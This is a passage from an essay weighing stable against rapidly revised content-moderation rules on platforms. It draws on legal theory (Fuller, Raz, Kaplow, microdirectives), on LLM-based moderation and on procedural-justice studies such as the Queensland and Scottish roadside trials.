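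Raz also argued that people need to know the law for long-term decisions as well as for what they do today, a reason for stability that does not depend on how fast they learn. A driver looking for a parking space needs only today's parking rules, but someone setting up a company needs some idea of what tax law will be in several years. Suppose a video maker spends 60 days on a documentary about a war. If the platform changes its rules on violent footage every 378 days, there is a 16% chance of a change before the film is finished. If it changes them every week, the wording will change at least eight times. Instant notice of each change would not recover the weeks already spent on the film. The case for stability is therefore much stronger for people who invest in a platform than for someone who posts a joke.

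### The argument from habit

A much older argument would apply even if everyone learned of every change at once. In the second book of the *Politics*, Aristotle worries that a proposal by the town planner Hippodamus, to honour anyone who discovers an improvement for the city, would encourage people to keep proposing new laws. He argues that changing laws is different from abandoning traditions in medicine, which had improved that way, because law has no power to make people obey except habit, and habits take time to form. If a new law is only slightly better, the city may lose more by getting citizens used to disregarding old laws than it gains from the improvement. Aristotle still thought some old laws should change, and mocked the customs of earlier Greeks, who carried weapons everywhere and bought their brides.

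James Madison used a related argument in 1788 to defend the proposed United States Senate, whose members would serve long terms and steady the government. Liberty Fund's *James Madison on the mischievous effects of mutable government in The Federalist* reprints part of his essay. Madison wrote that it does people little good to choose their own lawmakers if the laws change so often that nobody who knows them today can guess what they will be tomorrow. Frequent changes also benefit people with the money and time to follow them, at the expense of everyone else. In the table, when rules change weekly, a professional who checks every day is out of date 14% of the time, while an ordinary user who checks monthly is out of date 89% of the time. On a platform, the professionals include publishers' lawyers, but also spammers who study each edit for gaps. Madison thought the worst effect was that people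 lose their attachment to their government, because they do not respect one for long if it lacks order and stability.

The political scientist Steven Rhoads applied the idea to modern policymaking in *Social Experiments and the Habitual Force of Law* (1987). In a social experiment, a government tries out a policy to measure its effects. Each experiment changes the rules for somebody, and since people obey the law largely out of habit, frequent changes weaken the force of law in general. Rhoads concluded that governments should reserve experiments for important questions and forgo some that would otherwise be justified.

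Rhoads's argument implies that a series of sensible decisions can do harm. The team that adds a nickname to the list of slurs sees the benefit of that edit, while any loss of respect for the rules affects the whole platform, including teams that have not changed anything. If every team makes an edit whenever it does that team more good than harm, the platform will change its rules too often.

The argument from habit is a prediction about how people behave, so it bears on compliance and perceived legitimacy more than on the right to rule. The prediction could be wrong, because people may form a habit of following whatever the current instructions are, as air travellers do when security staff tell them to take off their shoes one month and leave them on the next. Platforms are also much younger than the customs Aristotle had in mind, and their users may never have formed a settled habit of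 obedience. Experiments on what people do when someone breaks an expectation are better evidence here than political essays.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a false message after an earthquake tells people to shelter in a building that is about to collapse. If the platform waits for users to learn a new rule before enforcing it, people could die. Defenders of stable rules can accept an immediate ban, as most people accept emergency regulations from governments, because the platform can delete the message without punishing those who shared it in good faith. They can also insist that the ban expire. This exception is harder to limit when a platform faces new scams and slurs every day and can call each one urgent. If a platform makes most of its rule changes as emergencies, its rules are no longer stable.

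The model leaves out people who never read the rules. Suppose half of users never look and the other half look every 15 days, which keeps the average rate the same. With changes every 378 days, the average share of time that users are out of date rises from 8% to 52%. Almost all of that time belongs to the users who never look, and in the model they would be out of date however slowly the rules changed. Stability might be worth little on platforms if people learned rules only by reading them, but they also learn by seeing which posts disappear and hearing friends complain. That kind of learning is slow, and people can rely on it only if what they saw last month still holds. On this view, what matters is how often enforcement changes, whether or not anyone has edited the published text.

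Macdonald argues in *The Fridge-Door Statute* that much modern legislation no longer fits the old assumption that the public can easily understand it, and that statutes now have several audiences. A platform's policy does too. Reviewers and AI models may need thousands of words of definitions, while users need perhaps a page. The users' page could stay the same for years even if the definitions changed every week.

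Relaxing a rule can harm people who relied on it. If a platform lifts its ban on an insulting nickname for a religious group, users who haven't heard about the change and still avoid the nickname risk no penalty. They are only more cautious than they need to be. But members of the group may have joined the platform because it banned such names. They lose that protection, and may have no way to plan around the change except to leave. A platform therefore needs to ask who was relying on the old rule before it calls a change harmless.

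The most promising way to combine stability with speed is to keep a principle fixed and let its details change. Raz accepted that governments have to issue many short-lived orders, but thought these orders do little damage to people's ability to plan if more durable general rules limit what they can do. A platform might keep the rule "do not demean people for their religion" for ten years while staff revise the list of banned slurs every morning. Someone who knows the rule can usually avoid the slurs without seeing the list.

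This works only if a person who had read just the principle could have guessed that the platform would object to the post. The nickname in the opening example was mocking, so its user might well have guessed. But a user could not have guessed that the platform would remove a news report for quoting the nickname, or that the list would include a term a group uses for itself. Details that nobody could predict from the principle are in substance new rules, so the argument from knowability applies to them in full.

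### What people believe about laws that change

If constancy matters as much as Fuller thought, we might expect ordinary people to see it as part of what law is. Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Are There Cross-Cultural Legal Principles?* with 3,054 people in eleven countries, including Brazil, Cambodia, Germany, India and the United States. Each participant read eight pairs of opposing statements, one pair for each of Fuller's principles, and chose the statement closer to their own view. For constancy, some participants chose between "Some laws change very frequently" and "No laws change very frequently", while others saw versions about whether laws could change very frequently.

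Participants who considered actual laws sided with Fuller's principles about 54% of the time, compared with 81% for those who considered what laws could be like. So people tended to believe that laws cannot violate the principles, although many also believed that existing laws do. The gap was statistically significant for every principle and in every country, but it was modest in India and the United Kingdom and large in Brazil and Poland. Hannikainen and colleagues give no separate percentage for constancy, but they report that participants tended to call a principle inviolable in 84 of the 88 combinations of country and principle. Even if all four exceptions involved constancy, it had that support in seven of the eleven countries.

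*Fuller and the Folk* (Donelson and Hannikainen, 2020), an earlier American study, gives constancy weaker support. In its survey of 242 adults, 57% of answers favoured the principle, which the study calls stability, against 70% for the principle that laws must be public. Stability was also the only one of the eight principles that people were significantly less likely to treat as necessary for law than as true of actual laws. They seemed to think that real laws are fairly stable but that laws could change often and still be laws. The larger study found the opposite, and its sample deserves more weight. But some of the American participants answered both questions side by side, which let them notice a contradiction, and they were less inclined across all eight principles to think that laws must meet Fuller's requirements.

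Support fell much further when Donelson and Hannikainen described particular laws. In one example, a state banned driving both above 80 kilometres per hour and below 85 on the same highway, so every driver broke the law. Participants sided with Fuller in 67% of their answers to abstract questions about what laws must be like. For concrete cases like this one, they denied that the measures were truly laws in only 21% of their answers.

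People therefore seem to see Fuller's principles as an ideal for law, but few deny that something falling short of them is still law. Neither study tested whether participants would obey a law that kept changing, or whether they expect constancy from a company. Given these results, a user who objects to weekly edits is probably appealing to a widely shared idea of what rules should be like, but the results don't show whether that user would also withdraw support from the platform.

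### Too many changes or too many rules

Even if people lose respect for an authority that keeps revising its rules, frequent change may not be the cause. Ruhl and Salzman (2003), in *Mozart and the Red Queen*, offer another explanation, the accumulation of rules over time, which they call regulatory accretion. They imagine a law professor who rules an island and writes only perfect rules, each clear, efficient and well meant. The subjects do their best to comply. But as the rules multiply, the subjects have more to learn and do, and the rules interact, so that complying with one can make it harder to comply with another. Violations therefore increase even though each rule is good on its own.

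Ruhl and Salzman wrote about American government agencies, and their evidence includes a survey of environmental lawyers, who saw the accretion of rules as a significant cause of noncompliance. They list "compliability" among accretion's implications for legitimacy. An authority that makes it impossible for well-meaning people to comply seems to break Fuller's terms of cooperation, as Rex did, even if it never changes a rule.

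Adding rules and changing them frequently are easy to confuse because they often happen together. Facebook's hate speech policy grew to many times its original length through repeated edits, and a user who gave up trying to follow it might blame either its length or the editing. Suppose one forum always has ten rules and replaces one every week, while another adds a rule every week and never alters the old ones. After five years, the first forum still has ten rules, but its members often don't know which ten. The second has 260 more rules than it started with, and a member who learned the early ones knows rules that still apply but is far from knowing them all.

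Length also makes it harder to keep up with changes. At 240 words a minute, Meta's full policy takes about 110 minutes to read, while Bluesky's takes about 13. People will check a long policy less often, which lowers r in the model and leaves them out of date for longer at any given pace of change. So accretion may be harmful partly because it makes even slow changes hard to follow.

The two explanations call for different remedies, which can conflict. Freezing the rules would satisfy a critic of frequent change but leave a bloated policy just as long. Shortening the policy means changing it, often a great deal at once, as Meta did when it trimmed its hate speech rules. Anyone who had learned the old version then had to find out which parts were gone. A defender of stable rules can support such a cut if it gives people less to learn and the platform then keeps the shorter text unchanged.

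## The case for fast revision

If a platform shortened its policy and then kept it unchanged, the short version would have to be right the first time, and defenders of fast revision doubt that anyone can manage that. Users invent new forms of abuse and new ways around old rules, and staff often discover what a sentence forbids only when a system starts applying it. Defenders argue that if staff can rewrite the sentence the same day, the rules will fit people's conduct better, and that better rules have a stronger claim to acceptance.

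The last step is not obvious, because on Buchanan and Keohane's account a good rule does not make an authority legitimate. But defenders of speed can make their claim about the institution instead of the rule. If an institution reliably finds and corrects its mistakes, people have some reason to go along even with a decision they dislike, because it is less likely to be wrong and won't last long if it is.

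### The practitioners' argument

Dave Willner and Samidh Chakrabarti make this case most fully. Willner helped write Facebook's earliest content policies and later led trust and safety (the industry's name for policing a platform) at OpenAI. Chakrabarti ran the civic integrity team at Meta. They then founded Zentropi, which builds AI moderation tools, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion.

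They argue first that harms change faster than slow systems can follow. In January 2026, people were using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress real people in photographs. In *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, Willner (2026) describes spending about an hour building a system to catch such requests, half on a first draft and half on difficult cases. The finished policy covered euphemisms such as "reveal what's hidden" as well as plain commands. When users find a new euphemism, staff can add a sentence to the policy, whereas under the older method they might wait months for relabelled data. In *Content Moderation for Evolving Policies using Binary Question Answering*, Mullick, Bhambhani and colleagues also describe policies that change with world events and automated systems that adapt poorly. Willner had not tested the new system on a second set of requests and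 expected it to do somewhat worse there, so the example is better evidence of how quickly staff can write a policy than of how well the policy works.

Speed also limits the damage from a bad rule. Suppose a badly worded rule makes a platform remove 1,000 harmless posts a day. If engineers need 90 days to relabel data and retrain a classifier, the platform will remove 90,000 of these posts. If staff can fix the wording in four hours, it will remove about 170.

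The remaining argument is that human reviewers adapt slowly. Willner and Chakrabarti (2024) write in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification* that large teams of them are slow to redirect when rules change. In a talk at Harvard, which Iyer (2024) published as *Transcript*, Willner said that reviewers read a policy, use it a few times, form a rough idea of it and then work from that idea, so their decisions lag behind each edit. Many also leave before they become expert. At Airbnb, where Willner worked, people on the outsourced trust and safety teams stayed about nine months on average. Even stable, well-trained teams can disagree. Willner recalled asking twelve Facebook employees, who had handled reports of child sexual abuse material for a year, to decide separately which images to report. They agreed about 40% of the time.

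A single model that reads the current text avoids this lag, and it may also keep people from learning that they can ignore a new rule. Almendares and Gilbert (2021), in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards*, show that when a state leaves a clear rule unenforced, people get a fairly clear signal that they can break it without punishment. A platform sends the same signal when it announces a ban months before its classifier can apply it.

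However, fast revision works only if the model follows the text of the rules, and many models fall back on what they learned in training. To prevent this, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, trained a small model on posts that each appeared many times, labelled as a violation under one policy and as acceptable under another, so the model could succeed only by reading the policy. On hate speech it reached an F1 score of 0.91, against 0.87 for GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model from 2024. On harassment it scored only 0.73, though GPT-4o did far worse. They tested the model only in English, mostly on data they had labelled themselves, and with policies clear enough for separate readers to agree on almost every case. Their results therefore support fast revision of clear rules but provide little evidence about vague ones.

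A single model also spreads a mistake everywhere at once, while a misunderstanding among human reviewers may stay in one office. Willner replies that one fixed set of biases is easier to study and correct than those of a workforce that is always being replaced. This is plausible, but it gives the platform an advantage only if somebody studies the model's biases.

### Kaplow on rules and standards

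Older legal theory helps to explain when frequent revision is worth the trouble. Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) treated the choice between rules and standards as a matter of cost. In an example from Kaplow's *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997), a rule might list the substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard would forbid releasing "hazardous" substances and leave a court to decide later which ones were hazardous.

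Rules take more work to write than standards because someone has to study the substances first, but standards take more work to apply because every factory has to guess what a court will decide and every court has to investigate. Kaplow concluded that rules suit conduct that happens often, such as dry cleaners disposing of their fluids, and standards suit situations that may never recur.

A simplified version of the comparison shows how AI changes it. Leaving aside any effect on how people behave, a rule pays for itself if

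F < n × T × (s − r)

where F is the cost of writing the rule and putting it into force, n is the number of cases a day, T is the number of days the rule lasts, and s and r are the costs of deciding a case under the standard and under the rule. Suppose a platform has 20,000 relevant cases a day and a specific rule saves five cents on each, or $1,000 a day. If relabelling and retraining cost $60,000, the rule must last 60 days to be worthwhile. If staff can edit a prompt and test it for $500, it need last only half a day. A ban on this week's scam slogan would be a waste of money under the first system and a good investment under the second.

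Kaplow saw no conflict between writing a rule in advance and changing it later. A rule that may change is less useful as guidance, but still useful. Kaplow also doubted the value of waiting, because courts sometimes leave a question open for decades and then settle it with little more information than they had at the start, while people go without guidance. On this reasoning, staff who are already sure that a nickname is abusive gain little by waiting for a quarterly review.

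The calculation leaves out the time people spend learning each new version. If a million users spend one minute each on an edit, that adds up to nearly 17,000 hours, however little the platform spent making it. Kaplow would reply that most people sensibly ignore details that don't concern them. Most drivers never learn which roads are closed to hazardous cargo, but the hauliers who carry it do. That may work for people who often post borderline material, but it doesn't help someone who uses a banned nickname once.

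### Microdirectives

In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), the law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett predicted a new form of law, the "microdirective," that would spare people the work of learning the rules. Lawmakers would set a goal, and machines would translate it into a catalogue of simple commands covering every situation. When a person faced a choice, a machine would send them the command that applied.

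Two years later, Casey and Niblett's *A Framework for the New Personalization of Law* used road junctions to explain the idea. A yield sign is a standard, because drivers must judge for themselves when to give way. A stop sign is a crude rule that applies even when the road is empty. A smart traffic light takes in data about conditions and shows each driver red or green. Drivers don't need to know how its program works, and engineers could change it every night without misleading anybody.

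The argument that people cannot keep up with changing rules assumes that they have to learn a rule before they need it, but a microdirective reaches them when they need it. Suppose a user starts typing the newly banned nickname at half past eleven, and the text box displays a message that the platform no longer allows it. The user can delete the word or post it anyway, but cannot claim ignorance, even if they have never read the policy. This kind of notice might also matter in law. According to Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation*, Montana once replaced its numerical speed limit with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, and the state's Supreme Court struck the law down for giving drivers too little notice. The article suggests that an app could supply the notice by working out the reasonable speed for the road, weather and time of day.

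The instruction has to reach the user before they act. The user in the opening example posted at nine o'clock, so no message at eleven could have helped, and microdirectives do not justify the noon removal. For someone still typing, the system must also be fast. Chakrabarti and colleagues say that real-time filtering requires an answer within a tenth of a second, and they report only that their own model takes less than a fifth. The platform must then stand by its answer. If the platform approves a joke in the text box and removes it an hour later, a user who relied on that approval is worse off than with no advice.

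Instructions also help people who want to cheat. Barry, Hatfield and Kominers (2021), in *Incentive Problems in Personalized Law*, imagine a liver patient who drinks to move up a personalised queue for treatment. A spammer could likewise keep rewording an advertisement until the text box accepted it. For areas such as tax, where evasion is common, Casey and Niblett suggest that the government could fix the law in advance and reveal it only after people have acted. This makes loopholes harder to find, but it also deprives honest people of notice. A platform that hid its spam rules this way could not defend revising them constantly on the grounds that everyone gets timely instructions.

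### A simulation of firms that game the rules

Fast revision is supposed to keep rules ahead of people who exploit them. Xufeng He (2026) tested a version of this claim with simulated companies in *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*. Each market had 80 firms that chose among seven strategies, from exceeding what the law required to openly breaking it. The firms learned from their profits over 240 periods and could copy successful competitors. The regulator set a limit on risky conduct and inspected some of the firms. The study compared five ways of regulating, with 30 runs of each, and measured results over the last 30% of the periods.

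The first regulator used a vague, fixed rule, and the second a precise, fixed rule. The third updated a precise rule whenever harm rose or too many firms clustered just inside the limit. The fourth learned by trial and error when to tighten or relax the limit and when to inspect more. The fifth also updated its rule, but it added some randomness to its inspections and checked outcomes, so it could act against firms that were causing harm even if they were within the limit. It had the same inspection budget as the regulator with the precise, fixed rule. In the table, "near the limit" is the share of firms just inside it, and "rule churn" measures how much the regulator changed things.

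| Regulation | Near the limit | Consumer harm | Rule churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague, fixed | 0.367 | 0.175 | 0 |
| Precise, fixed | 0.411 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Precise, updated | 0.409 | 0.194 | 0.244 |
| Self-taught regulator | 0.382 | 0.183 | 3.111 |
| Updated, with outcome check | 0.380 | 0.177 | 0.200 |

Updating a precise rule reduced harm by about 4%, but firms kept crowding the limit wherever it moved. The self-taught regulator cut harm by 9%, which is some support for changing rules more often, although it changed them far more than any other regulator did. The regulator with the outcome check cut harm by 12% while changing its rules least of the three that changed them at all. Removing the outcome check raised harm from 0.177 to 0.197, so most of the gain came from checking outcomes. Precision itself added harm, since the vague rule led to the least harm of all.

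The figures are not evidence about real firms, because he chose the payoffs and harms instead of estimating them from an industry. He also assumed that firms copy each other more readily when rules are precise. The simulation has no courts, lobbying or political delay. Each firm is told how far it is from the limit, so none has to find and read new wording, which is the problem that troubles defenders of stability. The outcome check works only where the regulator can observe the harm. The results are most useful as a warning that rapid edits may not be enough to defeat evasion.

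### Objections to fast revision

An instruction given on the spot does not help someone who has to plan, such as the video maker with the war documentary. Casey and Niblett say that people could also request their instruction early, much as taxpayers can ask for an advance ruling. But the answer would hold only until the rules next changed, unless the platform promised to honour it. A 90-day promise would give that person stability while the rules kept changing for everyone else.

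Kaplow is less accommodating and argues that a firm whose product may turn out to be dangerous should expect a possible ban, just as it expects storms and competitors. If the government promised compensation, firms would invest too much in dangerous products. By the same reasoning, the video maker should allow for the chance that the policy on violent footage will tighten. This is fair when the policy changes in response to real information about harm. Kaplow treats it differently when a government takes what people have built, and a platform that changed its policy to push out independent film-makers would be closer to that. Kaplow also assumes that investors can insure or spread their risks, which one person with one film can seldom do.

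The power to revise quickly can also serve the rule-maker's convenience. Casey and Niblett argue that one advantage of microdirectives is that governments could commit themselves in advance, so officials could not reinterpret the law afterwards to punish someone they disliked. That advantage disappears if the same officials can rewrite the program whenever they like. A platform could ban criticism of an advertiser at ten o'clock and lift the ban at four, and the system would apply each version equally to every user. Kaplow's analysis suggests that rule-makers go wrong when the costs and benefits of a change affect them unequally, and angering an advertiser affects a platform much more than losing a user's post. Willner acknowledged in the Harvard talk that the technology can sort posts for any purpose, including censorship.

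The old months-long delay restrained some abuses of this kind, since an edit had to be worth the expense. But it also held up a ban on digitally undressing strangers, and did not stop a company from ordering its reviewers to delete something by hand. Defenders of speed can reasonably ask for a better safeguard than slowness, such as publishing the log of prompt changes that Palla and colleagues propose.

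Quick correction also depends on someone noticing the mistake. If nobody detects the clumsy sentence for 30 days, the platform with slow retraining removes 120,000 harmless posts and the one with fast editing still removes about 30,000. Fast editing then cuts the damage by a factor of four, compared with more than 500 in the earlier calculation. Frequent editing also creates more mistakes to find. Suppose one edit in twenty is seriously wrong. A platform that edits once a quarter and takes 120 days to find and fix an error can expect six days of a wrong rule from each quarter's edit (0.05 × 120). A platform that edits daily will make an average of 4.5 bad edits in 90 days, and if each one lasts 30 days, they add up to 135 days of wrong rules, many overlapping. To do better than the slow platform, it has to find and fix each error within about 32 hours. Small daily edits may each do less harm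 than a large quarterly one, so the comparison is rough, but a platform that edits faster without also checking faster can easily make matters worse.

Microdirectives make mistakes harder to detect. If a user deletes a joke after a mistaken warning, there is no removed post on record and nothing to appeal. Casey and Niblett recognise a similar problem with algorithms that imitate judges, since the law would stop adapting if there were fewer new cases. Chakrabarti and colleagues say their system still lacks feedback from users' appeals.

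Finally, an aim can be too vague to bind anyone. Casey and Niblett point out that an algorithm told only to minimise accidents would set the speed limit at zero, so lawmakers must also state how much they value travel time, fuel and pollution. A platform must similarly decide how to weigh different errors. If it counts a slur left up as five times as bad as a joke wrongly removed, it should remove any post with more than a one-in-six chance of being a slur, compared with one in two if it counts the errors as equally bad. An aim such as "keep users safe" does not specify these weights, and staff could cite it in support of nearly any edit. A platform can test an aim by showing it to several people along with a proposed edit and asking each of them separately whether the edit serves it. If they often disagree, the aim is not restraining the people who write the rules.

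Some aims may never be settled enough to fix in advance. Casey and Niblett expect conventional lawmaking to survive where people disagree about a law's purpose, such as whether criminal sentences should punish or deter. Hate speech rules may be in the same position, since some people want them to protect a group's members from insult and others want them to stop only incitement to violence. Klass, in *Tailoring ex Machina*, goes further, arguing that lawmakers cannot fix their goals and weights beforehand because they revise what they want as they work out how to get it. Fast revision suits that way of working well, but microdirectives were supposed to bind the rule-maker through an aim fixed in advance. A platform that revises its aim as freely as its wording gives up that protection.

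## The case that fair procedure matters more than pace

Users may judge a platform by how it treats them, even when it can rewrite both its rules and its aims. If the procedural justice view is right, an explanation and a fair hearing would have done more than a slower rule change to help the user whose joke was removed at noon accept the decision. The main rival view, that people accept decisions that suit them, implies that neither fair treatment nor a slower change would have helped much.

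### Why people care how a decision is made

Research on procedural justice began with staged disputes. In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker had students play rival companies in a business contest, accused some of them of spying on the competition, and put them on trial. Some of the accused had a lawyer who argued only for them, while others had a lawyer working for the court. The experimenters had fixed the verdicts in advance. Students preferred an acquittal, but whatever the verdict, those with their own lawyer thought the trial fairer and were more satisfied with it.

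Thibaut and Walker distinguished two kinds of control that a party to a dispute might have. As Tyler summarises them, process control is the opportunity to present evidence, and decision control is power over the final decision. Thibaut and Walker thought people would let a judge decide as long as they could put their own case. They reasoned that presenting evidence gives people a better chance of a good result.

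In 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed a broader list of six criteria for a fair procedure. He arrived at them through reasoning rather than experiment, and researchers have been testing them since. The right-hand column applies them to the banned nickname.

| Criterion | What it asks | What it would mean for the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Equal treatment across persons and over time | Every post with the nickname goes, and the rules don't keep shifting |
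| Bias suppression | Decision-makers set aside self-interest and prejudice | Staff did not add the word to please an advertiser |
| Accuracy | Decisions rest on good information | The system can tell an insult from a quotation |
| Correctability | Someone can reverse a bad decision | The user can appeal |
| Representativeness | The views of those affected count | Staff heard from the religious group and from people who joke about it |
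| Ethicality | The process fits basic moral standards | The platform does not pretend the word was always banned |

Speed by itself violates only half of the consistency criterion, but it makes other criteria harder to meet because consulting people and checking facts take time.

In 1988, Allan Lind and Tyler gave a different explanation for why people value a say. They argued that people take a fair procedure as a sign that the group and its authorities regard them as members in good standing, and a dismissive one as a sign that they don't matter. If so, people should value a hearing even when it cannot change the decision. Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in an experiment where the experimenter set students a target for a task. Some students could comment before the target was final, others only afterwards, and the rest not at all. Those who commented beforehand thought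 the procedure fairest, but those who commented afterwards still rated it fairer than those who never commented did.

That result matters for quick rule changes, because a platform that acts overnight can seldom consult anyone first. It also carries a danger, since it suggests that a platform may gain some goodwill from a comment box nobody reads.

### From courtrooms to Chicago

Students in a mock trial have little to lose, but Tyler, in *The Role of Perceived Injustice in Defendants' Evaluations of Their Courtroom Experience*, interviewed people who had been defendants in traffic and misdemeanour courts. Their attitudes to judges and courts depended mainly on how fairly they thought they had been treated, and once Tyler took that into account, the result of the case explained nothing more. *Procedural Justice in Felony Cases* examined the same question among defendants facing serious charges,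 who had far more at stake.

For his largest early study, published as *Why People Obey the Law* in 1990, Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone in 1984 and 804 of them again a year later. He asked how far they felt obliged to obey the law, how often they broke everyday laws such as speed limits, and how the police or courts had treated them. People who considered the authorities legitimate reported breaking fewer laws. Among people who dealt with the police or courts between the two interviews, those who felt fairly treated came away believing more strongly in the authorities' legitimacy, and getting the result they wanted added little.

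Repeating the interviews let Tyler compare people's views before and after an encounter, which a single survey would not have allowed. But the study did not assign fair treatment at random. People may have remembered an officer as fair because the officer let them off, and the most law-abiding people may have had the most pleasant encounters.

Nearly all the early studies also concerned local officials whom the respondents had met in person, as *Governing amid Diversity* pointed out before extending the argument to a national institution. Whether the argument holds for authorities people have never met is a pressing question for platforms, because most users know the people who write the rules only through notices and removed posts.

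### What a fair overnight change would look like

Tyler and Mentovich divide fair procedure into fair decision-making (voice and neutrality) and fair personal treatment (trust and respect). A platform could try to meet these demands even when adding a word to its slur list overnight. It could apply the ban to advertisers and celebrities as well as ordinary users. It could give its reason in the removal notice ("people are using this word to harass members of a religious group") and take the post down without recording an offence against its author. It could also ask for comments while the ban was in force and promise to reconsider it within two weeks.

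None of these steps slows the edit. If procedural justice theory is right, they would do more for the platform's perceived legitimacy than waiting a month would. Users can also observe fair treatment without reading the current rules, so fair treatment can give them a reason to trust a platform whose rules they can't keep up with.

### Two trials at the roadside

To test whether fair treatment makes people think better of an authority, researchers have to vary only the treatment. The first large field trial of this kind was in Queensland, Australia, where police stop drivers at random for breath tests. Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues (2012), in *Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police*, randomly assigned 60 roadblocks to the usual procedure or a new one. The usual stop took less than 20 seconds, according to CrimeSolutions' *Queensland (Australia) Community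 Engagement Trial (QCET)*, a US government review of the trial.

At the other 30 roadblocks, officers carried a card that covered four elements of procedural justice. They conveyed neutrality by telling drivers that the police had chosen them at random. To show good motives, they talked about the harm drunk drivers do, including the number of deaths (Mazerolle, Antrobus and colleagues, *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy*). They invited suggestions about police work and ended by thanking the driver. A supervisor checked that they covered all four elements.

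The police handed out 21,000 questionnaires and got 2,762 (13.2%) back. Drivers who heard the longer script rated the police as fairer. Of these drivers, 17.4% said the stop had changed their views of the police, compared with 12.5% of the others. But the question didn't distinguish better views from worse ones, so, as CrimeSolutions notes, the direction of the change is unknown.

The minute-long conversation produced small gains on the measures with a clear direction. Satisfaction rose by 0.18 standard deviations and self-reported compliance by 0.07. If we picked one driver at random from each group, the one who heard the script would be more satisfied about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the script made no difference.

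MacQueen and Bradford (2015), in *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters*, tried to repeat the result in Scotland. They paired up 20 road policing units and randomly assigned one of each pair to the new approach during the Christmas road safety campaign of 2013. The officers objected to a script, so they received a list of key messages to work into the conversation and a leaflet to hand over. Drivers filled in questionnaires before and after the new approach began, so the study could subtract the change in the other units' results from the change in the test units' results.

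Drivers' ratings of fairness and satisfaction improved in the units that carried on as normal but not in the test units. The new approach had no significant effect on general trust in the police or on police legitimacy, though all seven estimates were negative. Only 816 of 12,431 questionnaires came back, and the falls in fairness and satisfaction, relative to the other units, were significant only at the looser 10% level. The evidence for harm is therefore weak, and the safer conclusion is that the approach did not help.

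Differences between the two settings may explain this. Queensland drivers normally got a few brusque instructions, so four sentences of explanation were a noticeable improvement. Scottish officers already explained stops and tried to put drivers at ease, and at least 80% of drivers gave positive answers to every question about the stop, so there was little room for improvement.

The officers may also have been part of the problem. *Where did it all go wrong?* (MacQueen and Bradford, 2016) draws on nine group interviews with the units that had tried the new approach. Many officers had misunderstood its purpose because instructions had passed down through several ranks. Scotland had just merged its eight police forces into one, and officers who felt that their own managers were treating them unfairly resisted parts of the experiment. They may have passed some of that resentment on to the drivers.

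Fair conduct can be taught when conditions are favorable. *Shaping Police Officer Mindsets and Behaviors* (Canales et al., 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned procedural justice training among 1,854 Mexico City officers. It found gains on every measure of the procedural justice model, including officers' behavior in the field. The trial concerned police conduct, so it leaves open how much more legitimate the public would consider the police.

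A platform's removal notice is a script that gives everyone the same words. Software will not deliver it resentfully, but it also cannot adapt to a worried user as Scottish officers adapted to worried drivers. The two road trials suggest that notices would help most on platforms that currently remove posts without any message, and that platforms that already explain their decisions well would gain little from adding another paragraph of thanks.

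### Evidence from social media users

In research published in 2021, Tyler, Matthew Katsaros and other colleagues also surveyed Facebook users whose posts the company had removed for breaking its rules. Those who thought the company had handled the matter more fairly were less likely to break the rules again.

Everyone in this group had lost a post, so the result can't be explained just by winners being happier than losers. But some users probably agreed that their post had crossed a line, and people who agree with a rule are likely both to call its enforcement fair and to follow it next time. The study therefore fits the theory, but agreement with the rules could also explain the result. Experiments that randomly give some users an explanation and others none are better evidence.

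### The case that outcomes decide

Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016) argue in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* that the field overlooked this problem for decades. They surveyed 500 articles on procedural fairness in 2009 and found that only 52 reported experiments that varied the actual procedure. Of these, three measured whether people accepted the decision. Most of the others showed that people who think a procedure is fair also accept the result, which doesn't show that a better procedure makes them accept it.

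Their own work separates the steps. A procedure can increase acceptance by making people think the process fair, if thinking it fair then makes them accept the result. A welcome outcome can work through the same route, because winners tend to think the process was fair, and it can also make people accept the decision directly. If we write *a* for the effect of the procedure on perceived fairness, *b* for the effect of perceived fairness on acceptance, and *e* for any direct effect of the procedure, then

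total effect of procedure = a × b + e

and if *c* is the effect of a welcome outcome on perceived fairness and *d* its direct effect on acceptance,

total effect of outcome = c × b + d

In one experiment, 312 travellers at Gothenburg's main station read about a proposed ban on religious symbols in local schools and said whether they supported it. They were then told whether the ban had been adopted or rejected, and whether a referendum or expert officials had decided. On a scale from 0 to 1, a referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.285, and getting the preferred outcome raised it by 0.196. The outcome had the larger effect on acceptance, however. On the seven-point scale the travellers used, getting the preferred outcome raised acceptance by about 2.4 points and a referendum raised it by about 0.6. The referendum's effect came through perceived fairness, while most of the outcome's effect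 was direct.

Esaiasson and colleagues ran 27 such comparisons. Nine involved real decisions, in which school classes were given about $290 each and chose between a party and a donation to Doctors Without Borders under different voting procedures. The outcome had a significant total effect on acceptance in all 27 comparisons, and the procedure in only seven. A simple average of the results gives an effect of 0.33 for outcome and 0.04 for procedure, a ratio of about eight to one, although Esaiasson and colleagues describe the outcome effect as about twice as strong. In a further experiment with 1,001 adults, about local bans on begging, the effect was 0.42 for outcome and a statistically insignificant 0.02 for procedure.

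The results on voice fit procedural justice theory least well. When an expert decided how to spend the class's money, letting students discuss the choice first made the procedure seem fairer but had almost no effect on their willingness to accept the decision.

These experiments also show how earlier studies could have found that outcomes hardly matter. If losing a case makes defendants think the court unfair, an analysis that compares only defendants who rate the court equally fair credits part of the outcome's influence to fairness. In 25 of the 27 Swedish comparisons, people who got what they wanted rated the same procedure as fairer. This effect cannot fully explain the earlier findings, because the outcome still had a large direct effect in Sweden after allowing for perceived fairness, but had none among Tyler's defendants. A courtroom, where someone deals with you personally, may be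 different from a public vote.

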